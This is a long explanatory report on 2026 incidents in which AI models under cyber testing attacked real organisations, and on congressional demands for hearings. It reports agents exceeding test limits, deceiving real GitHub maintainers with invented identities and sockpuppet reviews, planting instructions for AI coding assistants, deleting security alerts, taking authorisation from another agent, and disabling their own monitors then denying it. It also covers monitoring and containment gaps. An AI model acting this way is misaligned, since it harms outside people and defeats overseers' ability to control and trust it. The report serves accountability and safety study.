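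Irregular says that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that in that time it runs at least thousands of simulations across several models, often with different settings. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

That rate is difficult to interpret. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, but the 141,006 included runs outside Irregular's tests. Both rates also average over many different scenarios. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single evaluation, so the rate for that evaluation could have been far higher, but Irregular has not disclosed how many times it ran the evaluation.

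On detection, Irregular mainly argues that ordinary security monitoring does not work well on these tests. Monitoring tools look for signs of an attack, but the model is supposed to attack something, so the tools raise alarms about behaviour the testers asked for. There is also too much material for people to read. Irregular describes picking out the few harmful runs as "finding a needle in a highly suspicious haystack".

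This is a real difficulty when a test includes internet access on purpose. The argument is much weaker when a test is supposed to have no access, because the monitor only has to detect traffic to the outside world, not judge whether an attack is legitimate. Anthropic's wider search in September started in roughly this way, by looking for public internet addresses in the transcripts. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that keeping a model offline is a matter of "basic control measures".

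Other specialists criticised Irregular's post itself. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey noted that the post gives three different reasons for the name clash: a human mistake, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that new domains appear after engineers have designed a test. Continuously rechecking names would be the right remedy only for the last of these, and Irregular does not say which one applied. Woodward also objected that outsiders could not verify the account, which gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for checking them. The Record pointed out that Irregular had not disclosed the total number of incidents.

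Irregular's claim that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" also conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each incident had its own scenario. A clash of names cannot explain why Mythos 5 could reach PyPI or how the research model got out through its targets. Irregular may have meant only the incidents that involved the real domain, including other customers' incidents, but it barely discusses the rest in its post. The criticism of Irregular went too far on one point. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether the affected third parties had been told, but Irregular stated in its post that it made sure they were.

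Irregular has disabled the evaluation with the clashing name. It says it is expanding its manual review of what models do, setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and planning to recheck the names it uses before each run. It also wants to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

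Irregular does not want that to be permanent. It argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what a model would do for them. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* treats this as one of the post's central points. Anthropic accepts part of the argument. Its new rules allow internet access in some tests, after it and the tester have determined whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

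### Where the two companies place responsibility

Both companies called the incidents a "mutual failure", according to CTech's *After OpenAI, Anthropic reveals AI hacking incidents linked to Israeli startup Irregular*, but their own accounts differ in emphasis. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a commitment about how to make repairs rather than an acceptance of sole blame, since the same post attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. By the end of August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had relied on one layer of defence and paid too little attention to outside tests. It had also begun to treat the models' conduct as a separate failure from the operational one.

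Irregular takes direct responsibility for the name. It is vaguer about its responsibility for the internet connection, which it describes as a problem of setup and communication and as a question for the whole industry. It has also given different impressions of the models' role. In its post, Irregular says the attacks on the real domain show nothing particularly notable about any model, because most advanced models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Frenkel that the models had made the company's error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways.

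The published facts support a clearer division of responsibility than either company offers. Irregular built the environments and chose the name of a real business. Anthropic wrote the prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access, ran the models without their usual filters, and had records of the first break-ins for months before it looked at them properly. Anthropic's software also prevented the early Opus 4.6 from quitting. It remains unclear who left the connections open and whether the two companies had ever agreed which of them would check.

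## Other outside tests that reached real targets

Three other cases were already public when the House members wrote. OpenAI's and Meta's models had each attacked a real target from Irregular's environment, and UK AISI had found agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models acting against real people during its own test. None of the three caused nearly as much damage as was reported at Hugging Face. But in AISI's test, an agent made up fictitious people to deceive real ones, which AISI had never seen before.

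### OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to incidents involving Anthropic's models, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had attacked a real website. The set-up closely resembled the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 had gone wrong. It was a capture-the-flag exercise, the prompt ruled out internet access, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. According to OpenAI, a model got into the real site through what appeared to be a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI published this account on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was unfinished.

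OpenAI did not name the model or the website. The website was probably the one that Opus 4.7 attacked, since Irregular later confirmed that several customers' models had targeted the same domain.

The incident and the Hugging Face break-in both involved OpenAI models but had little else in common. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together, used a zero-day to get online, and often wrote that they had no permission. In Irregular's test, internet access was already open, and OpenAI says the model mistook the website for part of the exercise. That is plausible, but OpenAI has published no reasoning traces from the run to support it. Anthropic initially gave a similar explanation for its own incidents, but later reported that Opus 4.7 had recognised the website as real in all four runs and carried on.

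OpenAI promised to review how it approves outside tests, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and to agree in advance on when a tester must stop a run.

### Meta's model and the changed database

The Information first reported Meta's incident on 5 August, saying that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in that day, but not the changes. Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on legal technology and security, still treated the changes as unconfirmed on 10 August.

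Meta later said that a prerelease version of the model had exploited a vulnerability in early July, accessed information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Meta's security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity. So the original report was right that the model had altered something, although a website's database is narrower than "internal systems". The public still does not know whose website it was or what the model changed.

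Irregular said the cause was the same fault in its environment that Anthropic had reported. It also said the incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action", in a statement quoted by Gold (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, objected that this was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went to publish its malicious package. Irregular's description fits what OpenAI reported much better. It is hard to judge whether it fits Meta's case, because nobody has described the vulnerability.

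A source told Gold that some test environments have limited internet access on purpose, to imitate real threats, and that this case involved a rare "issue in the setup". In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the company had not configured its isolation controls for the tests, and mentioned time pressure. These statements suggest that Irregular ran some tests online and others offline, and used the wrong settings in this case. Lahav also said Irregular fixed the error the same day. He must have meant the day the company found out, because the known incidents in its environment run from January to July.

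In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into systems at three companies during a test in May. Martin had asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other clients had had the same problem, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular now described all four companies' cases as one issue and said it had told the developers concerned in late July. If so, Irregular already knew about Google when it declined to answer Martin. The House members did not know about Google when they wrote their letters three days later.

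Constantin argues that the incidents involving four labs' models trace to one badly configured environment, so they are about managing a supplier rather than what the models can do. This is a fair warning against counting each announcement as a separate failure of containment. But the article wrongly places all the incidents in May, when Anthropic's began in January and Meta's happened in July. The faulty environment also explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why they broke into them. Models from four developers all did so when given the same opening, so the problem is unlikely to be peculiar to one company's training.

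### UK AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. The agents had to break into three connected networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. It included no rules about what they could do on the internet.

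In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The difference is weaker evidence about the two models than it looks, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, the site where developers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

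The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the intended target will install. The Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. It submitted a change that contained malicious code and presented it as a fix for a crash. The project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them and tried to persuade them to accept it.

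A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduced on his blog, shows what followed over about a day and a half. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented names and sent files. It hid instructions in a bug report, hoping AI coding assistants would carry them out. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a seemingly independent review. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so they would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to appear harmless. A maintainer refused the change.

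AISI could not establish when or to what extent the agent understood that these people were real. The cover-up shows that the agent expected someone to object to the code, but the agent could have expected the same of a simulated maintainer.

Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, used it to look for a way into the range, and registered accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range. The setup did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

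AISI found that none of this caused real-world harm, but it says some actions had a limited real-world effect. In one instance, a member of the public who was suspicious of the malicious code ran it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

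AISI's other reassurance, that no agent escaped its sandbox, is also accurate, but the sandbox only separated the agents from AISI's own systems and was never meant to protect anyone on the internet. No agent tried to break through it. Willison was surprised to learn from AISI's technical report that the agents had run without network restrictions. Since the filters were off too, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

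He has a point about the risk of attacks in general, and AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. But AISI had not expected agents to use the connection to deceive people. A faulty task also explains only some of the runs. In those, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds, but in others the agent had all the instructions it needed and behaved the same way.

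The agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The team was relying on general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI has since said it will require a specific justification for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an outside review by METR.

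### Which models escaped?

The table covers the tests in which agents acted against people or organisations outside the test. It includes Google's case and Anthropic's fourth incident, which became public only after the letters.

| Case | Who ran the test | Internet meant to be reachable? | How the models got out | Who was affected | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI | No | Zero-day in OpenAI's package store | Hugging Face and users of some other services | Hugging Face |
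| Anthropic, four incidents | Anthropic, with Irregular | No | Connection left open by mistake | Four outside parties, plus machines that ran the malicious package | Anthropic, in later reviews |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Irregular | No | Connection left open by mistake | One website | Irregular |
| Meta | Irregular | No | Connection left open by mistake | One website | Irregular |
| Google | Irregular | No | Connection left open by mistake | Three companies | Irregular |
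| UK AISI | UK AISI | Yes | Used the access they had | Maintainers and users on GitHub | UK AISI |

Of the cases that reached outside systems, only the Hugging Face case was properly an escape. The 19 July break-in at OpenAI's own research computers was also an escape, but it stayed within OpenAI's systems. In the Speaker letter, Rep. Greg Casar and his colleagues distinguished escapes from other cases. They wrote that OpenAI's model had "reportedly" escaped and that Anthropic's models "left the testing environment", which is true whether or not there was a barrier. Casar's office dropped the distinction when it announced the letter. In the Anthropic letter, which his office published, the members described the British case accurately and did not call it an escape.

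Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester went further in a letter to Meta on 7 August, which refers to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The letter also says that a misconfiguration had left the access unblocked. Nobody has published evidence that Meta's model made any such effort. The phrase is more accurate for two of Anthropic's models, which reached the internet by an indirect route, but neither had to get past a barrier.

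Headlines varied just as much. CyberScoop's headline referred to "AI sandbox escape incidents", though in the article Irregular said it had provided the internet access unintentionally. Defense One correctly reported in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) that the models were "inadvertently given access to the internet". Pinsent Masons titled its article on the British case *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The word "unprompted" doesn't describe how the agents got online. It is accurate in the sense that nobody had told them to attack outsiders, though AISI accepts that its own design choices helped make the attacks possible.

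Robinson warned against treating the summer's disclosures as one escape repeated several times, and included a case that involved no break-in. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had cheated on a benchmark by downloading the answers from GitHub, a public site. The firm's network settings allowed access to GitHub so that the model could install software.

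The last column of the table supports a different complaint, made by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. She said she was taken aback by how long the developers took to notice the incidents and by the lack of real-time monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). Hugging Face caught the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Where the dates are known, the incidents in Irregular's environment came to light weeks or months later. Only UK AISI caught its agents while the tests were still running, and by then they had been active for three days.

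## The request to Speaker Johnson for sworn testimony

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a reply from Johnson to the request for hearings, and neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have testified to the House about the incidents. Republican committee chairs could have invited either man without Johnson's approval. Democrats will be able to invite them once they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027.

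### The members' argument

Casar and colleagues began by telling Johnson that advanced AI models posed "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people", citing the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as evidence. They wrote that the incidents were serious in themselves but might also be "the canary in the coal mine", an early sign of worse to come if models kept advancing without regulation. They said institutions such as hospitals and banks could quickly be in danger.

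The Democrats also wrote that AI chief executives had predicted unemployment on a scale not seen since the Great Depression, and that companies were already citing AI as a reason for layoffs. They argued that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to any of this. They wanted open hearings to establish what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. The chief executives would testify under oath, and independent experts would explain the dangers to the public.

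The passage on jobs has little to do with the rest. Sandbox escapes and layoffs have different causes, and different House committees deal with them. The passage may explain why the members asked for the heads of the largest AI companies instead of only the two they had mentioned, since unemployment would concern the whole industry. But it also weakened the request, because a chair could have met much of it by holding a hearing mainly about jobs, without asking anyone about the break-ins.

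The warning about hospitals and banks is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. Nobody has reported a hospital or bank among the victims, though Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into. The models were also running without the safeguards used in public products. But companies will keep testing stronger models without those safeguards, and many hospitals are probably easier targets than Hugging Face. The warning was reasonable, although the members did not say how likely a larger catastrophe was.

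### How accurate was the letter?

Most of the claims about OpenAI are accurate, but one understates what happened. The members wrote that "a model" had escaped, although OpenAI had already said that two were involved. They also said the model had roamed the internet "without detection for days". OpenAI did not detect it for days, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

The members described Anthropic's incidents less carefully. They wrote that models "left the testing environment to hack another entity", which suggests that the models set out to attack an outsider. The models were in fact trying to complete an exercise. The members also left out the misconfiguration, although they mentioned it in their letter to Amodei. Without that detail, Johnson could easily have concluded that Claude had broken out in the same way as OpenAI's models.

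The House Democrats wrote that Anthropic had failed to detect attacks "for months", which was true of at least the earliest of the three. A fourth incident, still unknown when they wrote, had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

The members gave no source for the unemployment forecast. The best-known such forecast comes from Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. A rate of 20% would be the highest since the 1930s, but 10% would not, since unemployment reached that level in 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020. Some companies have cited AI when cutting jobs, but that does not prove AI was the reason.

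The letter's most exaggerated claim is that Congress had "completely failed to respond". Johnson had set up a bipartisan House task force on AI in February 2024, and it published its proposals that December, as he recalled in remarks transcribed in Turton's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee had also asked Altman for a briefing a week before the letter. But Congress had passed no law on how companies must test or contain advanced models, and Johnson said in September that fast progress at the leading companies had made much of the earlier work obsolete.

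Several states had passed AI laws, so the models were not advancing entirely "without regulation". Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Who can make a hearing happen

Under House rules, a committee decides whether to hold a hearing, and in practice its chair makes that decision. This is why the members asked Johnson to "work with the committees of jurisdiction", the committees whose assigned subjects cover AI. A Speaker cannot simply order a hearing, but he has political influence over the chairs because he leads their party, has a large say in who gets those positions, and controls what reaches the House floor.

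| | Call a hearing | Compel a witness to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Yes | Yes, if the committee has delegated the power |
| Majority of a committee | Yes, and it can force a meeting if the chair refuses | Yes, by vote |
| Speaker | No, but can press the chairs | Not alone |
| Minority members | No, but can add witnesses to a hearing already called | No, but can propose a subpoena |

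The chairs of the Energy and Commerce, Science, and Homeland Security committees could each have invited Altman or Amodei to testify. So could the chair of the Oversight Committee, which may investigate almost any subject. The Next Web's headline, "Only Mike Johnson can make it happen", was therefore too strong, though the article adds that Republican chairs also control scheduling.

A witness can decline an invitation, but a subpoena is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. House Rule XI lets a committee issue one by majority vote, and most committees have delegated the power to their chairs. If a witness refuses to comply, the committee needs the full House to enforce the order. The House can hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue to enforce the subpoena.

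Rule XI also gives a committee's minority the right to call its own witnesses. If most of the minority members ask before a hearing ends, the chair must allow them at least one day of testimony on the same subject. This would have been little help in questioning Altman or Amodei, because the chair must already have called a hearing on the subject and the minority cannot force anyone to appear. It is more useful for hearing from independent experts, who are usually willing to testify.

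Minority members can also propose a subpoena in committee, but they need some votes from the majority to pass it. In July 2025, Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat who later signed the Speaker letter, moved to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Her motion passed an Oversight subcommittee because three Republicans voted with the Democrats. Casar and his colleagues would also have needed Republican votes, and no Republican had signed their letter.

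### What an oath adds

Lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. The federal false-statements law covers investigations by congressional committees and carries up to five years in prison. The law firm Morrison Foerster reminded companies of this liability in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). Perjury, which does require an oath, generally carries the same maximum. An executive who knowingly lied to a committee investigating the incidents would risk prosecution whether or not they were under oath.

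The oath makes more difference at a general hearing. For testimony to Congress, the false-statements law applies only to an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee or another congressional body, and a witness at a broad hearing on AI policy could argue that it was neither. The perjury law doesn't have that limit, so a sworn witness could still be prosecuted for lying. Swearing in a witness is also easy, because a chair can administer an oath without a subpoena or a vote. Some committees swear in every witness, while others rarely do.

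The same limit applies to the members' letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. Casar and Matsui wrote as individual members, without a committee's authority, so the false-statements law probably did not cover the companies' answers. The companies had other reasons to be truthful, including their reputations and the risk of lawsuits, but a formal committee investigation would have given members more assurance that the answers were true.

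Sworn testimony matters most where the public has only a company's word, as with OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. A committee could question the people involved under oath, compare their testimony with internal records, and publish what it obtained. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public, and notes that committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. A subpoena could therefore be a more effective way to get the logs than asking the companies to release them.

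### The invitation to Amodei in 2025

The Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had already asked Amodei, one of the two chief executives, to testify. On 26 November 2025 it invited him to a joint hearing of two of its subcommittees on 17 December. Two weeks before the invitation, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people had intervened mainly at important decisions.

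The committee asked Amodei to attend but did not subpoena him. Anthropic instead sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and the committee went ahead with him.

The case shows that Republican chairs were willing to question an AI company in public and could arrange it within weeks. In that case, though, Anthropic had uncovered a foreign attack and was there partly to provide expertise. In the summer of 2026, the companies' own models were the attackers, and the members were asking whether the companies had been negligent.

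The substitution also raises the question of whether a chief executive is the best witness. Graham probably knew more about testing models than Amodei did, and the OpenAI employees who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would know more about that decision than Altman. Technical staff could better explain the causes, but only a top executive can answer for how much the company spent on containment or promise to change its policy. Casar's request for chief executives makes most sense as a way to hold the companies responsible and obtain commitments, with technical witnesses also testifying.

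### Johnson's position before and after the letter

Johnson had spent the year arguing for light regulation. In March he told a technology forum that America would win the AI race if "government resists the siren song of control" and industry acted as a "patriotic partner", Fox News reported. On 20 March he and the chairs of the Energy and Commerce, Judiciary and Science committees promised to act on the Trump administration's AI framework, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). Two of those committees were obvious places for the hearings Casar wanted. Their chairs could have acted without Johnson, but they had already publicly sided with him on AI policy.

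Johnson met Altman in early June. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* listed Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, among the people Altman planned to meet on 3 June. Altman was in Washington to argue against requiring companies to get federal approval before releasing a model. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with his message, that he instead wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money and scientists to test models.

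Johnson called his meeting with Altman very good and productive, according to The Next Web, and described a "light touch" framework meant to prevent some of AI's harms. Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the House plan would "not over-regulate and stifle innovation" but would still protect people. Johnson did not oppose hearings in these remarks. But he and Altman wanted broadly the same kind of regulation, and they met before either knew about the attack on Hugging Face.

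A spokesman for Johnson did not respond to MeriTalk after the letter arrived. On 13 September, Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). On 16 September, Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

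Johnson stated what he wanted most clearly on 29 September, when he told CNBC he hoped AI guardrails would be voluntary (Stan, 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Hours later he attended a White House lunch with Trump and technology executives, including Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Johnson said afterwards that he had urged such a meeting for weeks.

The executives signed a voluntary accord that Johnson summarised as "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". He promised that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but did not commit to any legislation, Roll Call reported. The White House text left open whether the commitments might later become law.

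This was not a reply to Casar. Johnson had now met both men whom Casar wanted to question, but neither meeting was the open hearing with sworn answers that Casar had asked for. Johnson told reporters that the executives wanted to take "accountability and ownership". The accord could help if the companies follow it, since outside reviewers might have noticed that Anthropic's test machines were online. But it gave the public no new account of what had happened in the summer.

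### The hearings that did take place

House committees continued to hold hearings on AI, including a Science subcommittee hearing on 1 December about the technology's benefits. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists as witnesses the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-founder of a drug-design company, the head of a space biotechnology company and the head of a veterans' accessibility group. It lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

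A hearing scheduled for 10 December comes closer to what the members wanted. It will examine whether the United States is ready for a major incident involving advanced AI and weaknesses in encryption, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*. Ramirez is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee holding it. The four listed witnesses include Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They could provide some of the independent expertise the members had asked for. But no AI developer is on the list, so members will have nobody to question about decisions inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

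The case of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most advanced models, makes it hard to argue that a Republican House had no practical way to question a technology chief executive. Three Republican-led House committees arranged a transcribed interview with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 1 December about matters that included American export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that they kept the date after Nvidia's board reinstated him in November. Committees normally conduct transcribed interviews in private, while Casar had asked for something more public.

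### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Two days after the vote, Morrison Foerster expected them to hold more than 250 of the 435 House seats. They will choose the committee chairs when the new Congress meets on 3 January, and Jeffries is due to replace Johnson as Speaker. Incoming chairs can already send letters and ask companies to preserve records, but they cannot issue subpoenas until their committees have organised and adopted rules.

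A request made to Johnson does not bind his successor, so Casar or another member would have to raise it again. Casar is well placed to do so. *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that he will again lead the Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet Jeffries weekly. He also sits on the Oversight Committee, which has a wide enough remit to investigate the incidents without a dispute over jurisdiction. Ramirez would be an obvious candidate to chair the cybersecurity subcommittee if she keeps her place on it.

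Morrison Foerster expects committees across Congress to hold hearings with technology and AI leaders, and names Energy and Commerce as the main House committee for the subject. That is a forecast by a firm that advises companies facing investigations. The incoming chairs' own statements are less specific:

- Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the Oversight Committee, issued a two-word statement on election night: "Lawyer up."
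- Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the Science chair, called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026).

Neither statement commits a committee to calling Altman or Amodei to testify. Lofgren's first priority was to stop what she called Trump's politicisation of science, and Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Democrats also want to investigate immigration enforcement, corruption and the war with Iran. An inquiry into the AI incidents would have to share hearing time and staff with all of these.

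If a committee invites the two chief executives, it may not need a subpoena. Morrison Foerster notes that committees usually prefer to negotiate with witnesses, because enforcing a subpoena is difficult. Altman and Amodei both testified to Senate committees in 2023, so neither has a general objection to appearing. If one of them refused, a Democratic House could hold him in contempt, but the Trump administration's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

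## The written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI letter contains 23 numbered questions with 33 lettered parts, and the Anthropic letter contains 17 questions with 28 parts. Thirteen subjects appear in both letters, often in almost the same words. The members asked ten more questions only of OpenAI, mainly about its safety policy and earlier tests, and four only of Anthropic.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | What would answer it |
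|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline, and data the models took | 1 | 1 | Dates and a list |
| Other internal uses of the same models | 3 | 2 | A list |
| When the company could have stopped the models | 5 | 3 | A judgement about past decisions |
| Earlier warnings | 6 | 4 | Internal documents |
| Guardrails, and work on self-improving AI | 7 | 7 | A commitment |
| Monitoring | 8 | 8 | A description of the systems |
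| Goals, prompts, scoring and reasoning traces | 12 | 9 | Documents, and an interpretation of them |
| Boundary crossings in the past year | 13 | 10 | A number |
| Safety training and tools of the models | 14 | 11 | A description |
| Newly discovered vulnerabilities | 16 | 12 | A number and a list |
| Other incidents | 18 | 13 | A number, and how sure the company is of it |
| Rules for reporting incidents | 21 | 14 | A document |
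| What the company still does not know | 23 | 17 | A judgement |

### Timeline, monitoring and warnings

In question 1, the members asked when each test began, when the models reached other companies' systems, when the developer found out, and what data the models had accessed, kept or exposed. The most awkward part for OpenAI was 1e, about how the company first learned of the Hugging Face attack and whether Hugging Face had noticed it first. OpenAI had written on 21 July that its own team discovered the activity. But two people told Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

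The members often wrote as if a single agent had carried out the attack, although OpenAI staff had told the Black Hat conference five days earlier that agents had worked together. Their question "When did the agent begin the test?" has no single answer because about 700 agents took part.

In question 8, the members asked OpenAI whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. Reuters' sources had said that staff found it hard to watch the many tests OpenAI runs at once, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. The answer was close to yes. OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs. On 26 August it confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road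 ahead* (2026) that this monitoring had not covered the tests behind the attack.

The members also asked for the reason. A plausible one is the computing power required, since OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. OpenAI also calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it made that calculation after using hindsight to improve how well its monitors spot this kind of behaviour, and they might still miss a different kind of attack.

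The members asked both companies whether anyone inside or outside had warned them of such an incident (OpenAI 6, Anthropic 4). The answers bear on negligence, which the members raised in both letters, because a company that ignored a warning is harder to excuse than one that was surprised.

OpenAI had itself published one warning in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model released in February. It describes a practice network in which the model had triggered too many security alerts to finish its task. The model found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the error, the model kept trying similar tricks. OpenAI therefore knew five months before the Hugging Face break-in that a model would exploit faults in the test set-up itself, although nothing real was at risk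 and covering one's tracks is a normal part of an attack exercise. The episode is also relevant to questions 10 and 12c, on when OpenAI first knew that models could get around sandboxes and whether they had cheated in other tests.

### What the models were told and what they wrote

The members asked both companies for the exact task prompt, the scoring incentives and the reasoning traces (OpenAI 12, Anthropic 9). If a company would not provide the traces, it could describe in detail what they showed. The members particularly wanted to know whether the models had reasoned about hiding their activity, avoiding shutdown or gaining more access than the task needed.

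Reasoning traces can change the interpretation of an event. In one trace that OpenAI later published, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to carry on. A record of commands alone would have shown only a delay, not that the agent had accepted permission from another agent that had no right to give it.

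In a related question (OpenAI 14, Anthropic 11), the members asked whether the models had the same safety training as public ones or were "helpful-only", meaning trained to carry out requests, even harmful ones. They also asked for a list of the models' tools, credentials and network access. The answers would help distinguish what the models could do in a test from what a customer could get them to do.

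### Boundary crossings inside the companies

The members asked each company how many times in the past year a model it uses in its own work had gone outside its authorised limits (question 13 to OpenAI, question 10 to Anthropic). Their examples were leaving a sandbox, entering a system without permission, obtaining credentials, evading or disabling monitoring, and changing its own permissions. They also asked the companies to classify each case as training, evaluation or everyday internal use, and to say how many they had disclosed.

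This may be the most useful question in either letter, because the members asked for a rate instead of an account of incidents that were already public. But they did not define an occurrence, so two companies with identical records could give very different totals. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or about 700. Anthropic had found six runs and reported three incidents, while UK AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs. The members also referred to "internally deployed" models but asked about training and evaluation, so a company could reasonably include or leave out its test runs.

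Events in October showed why the members were right to ask about everyday work too. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports two cases from internal coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

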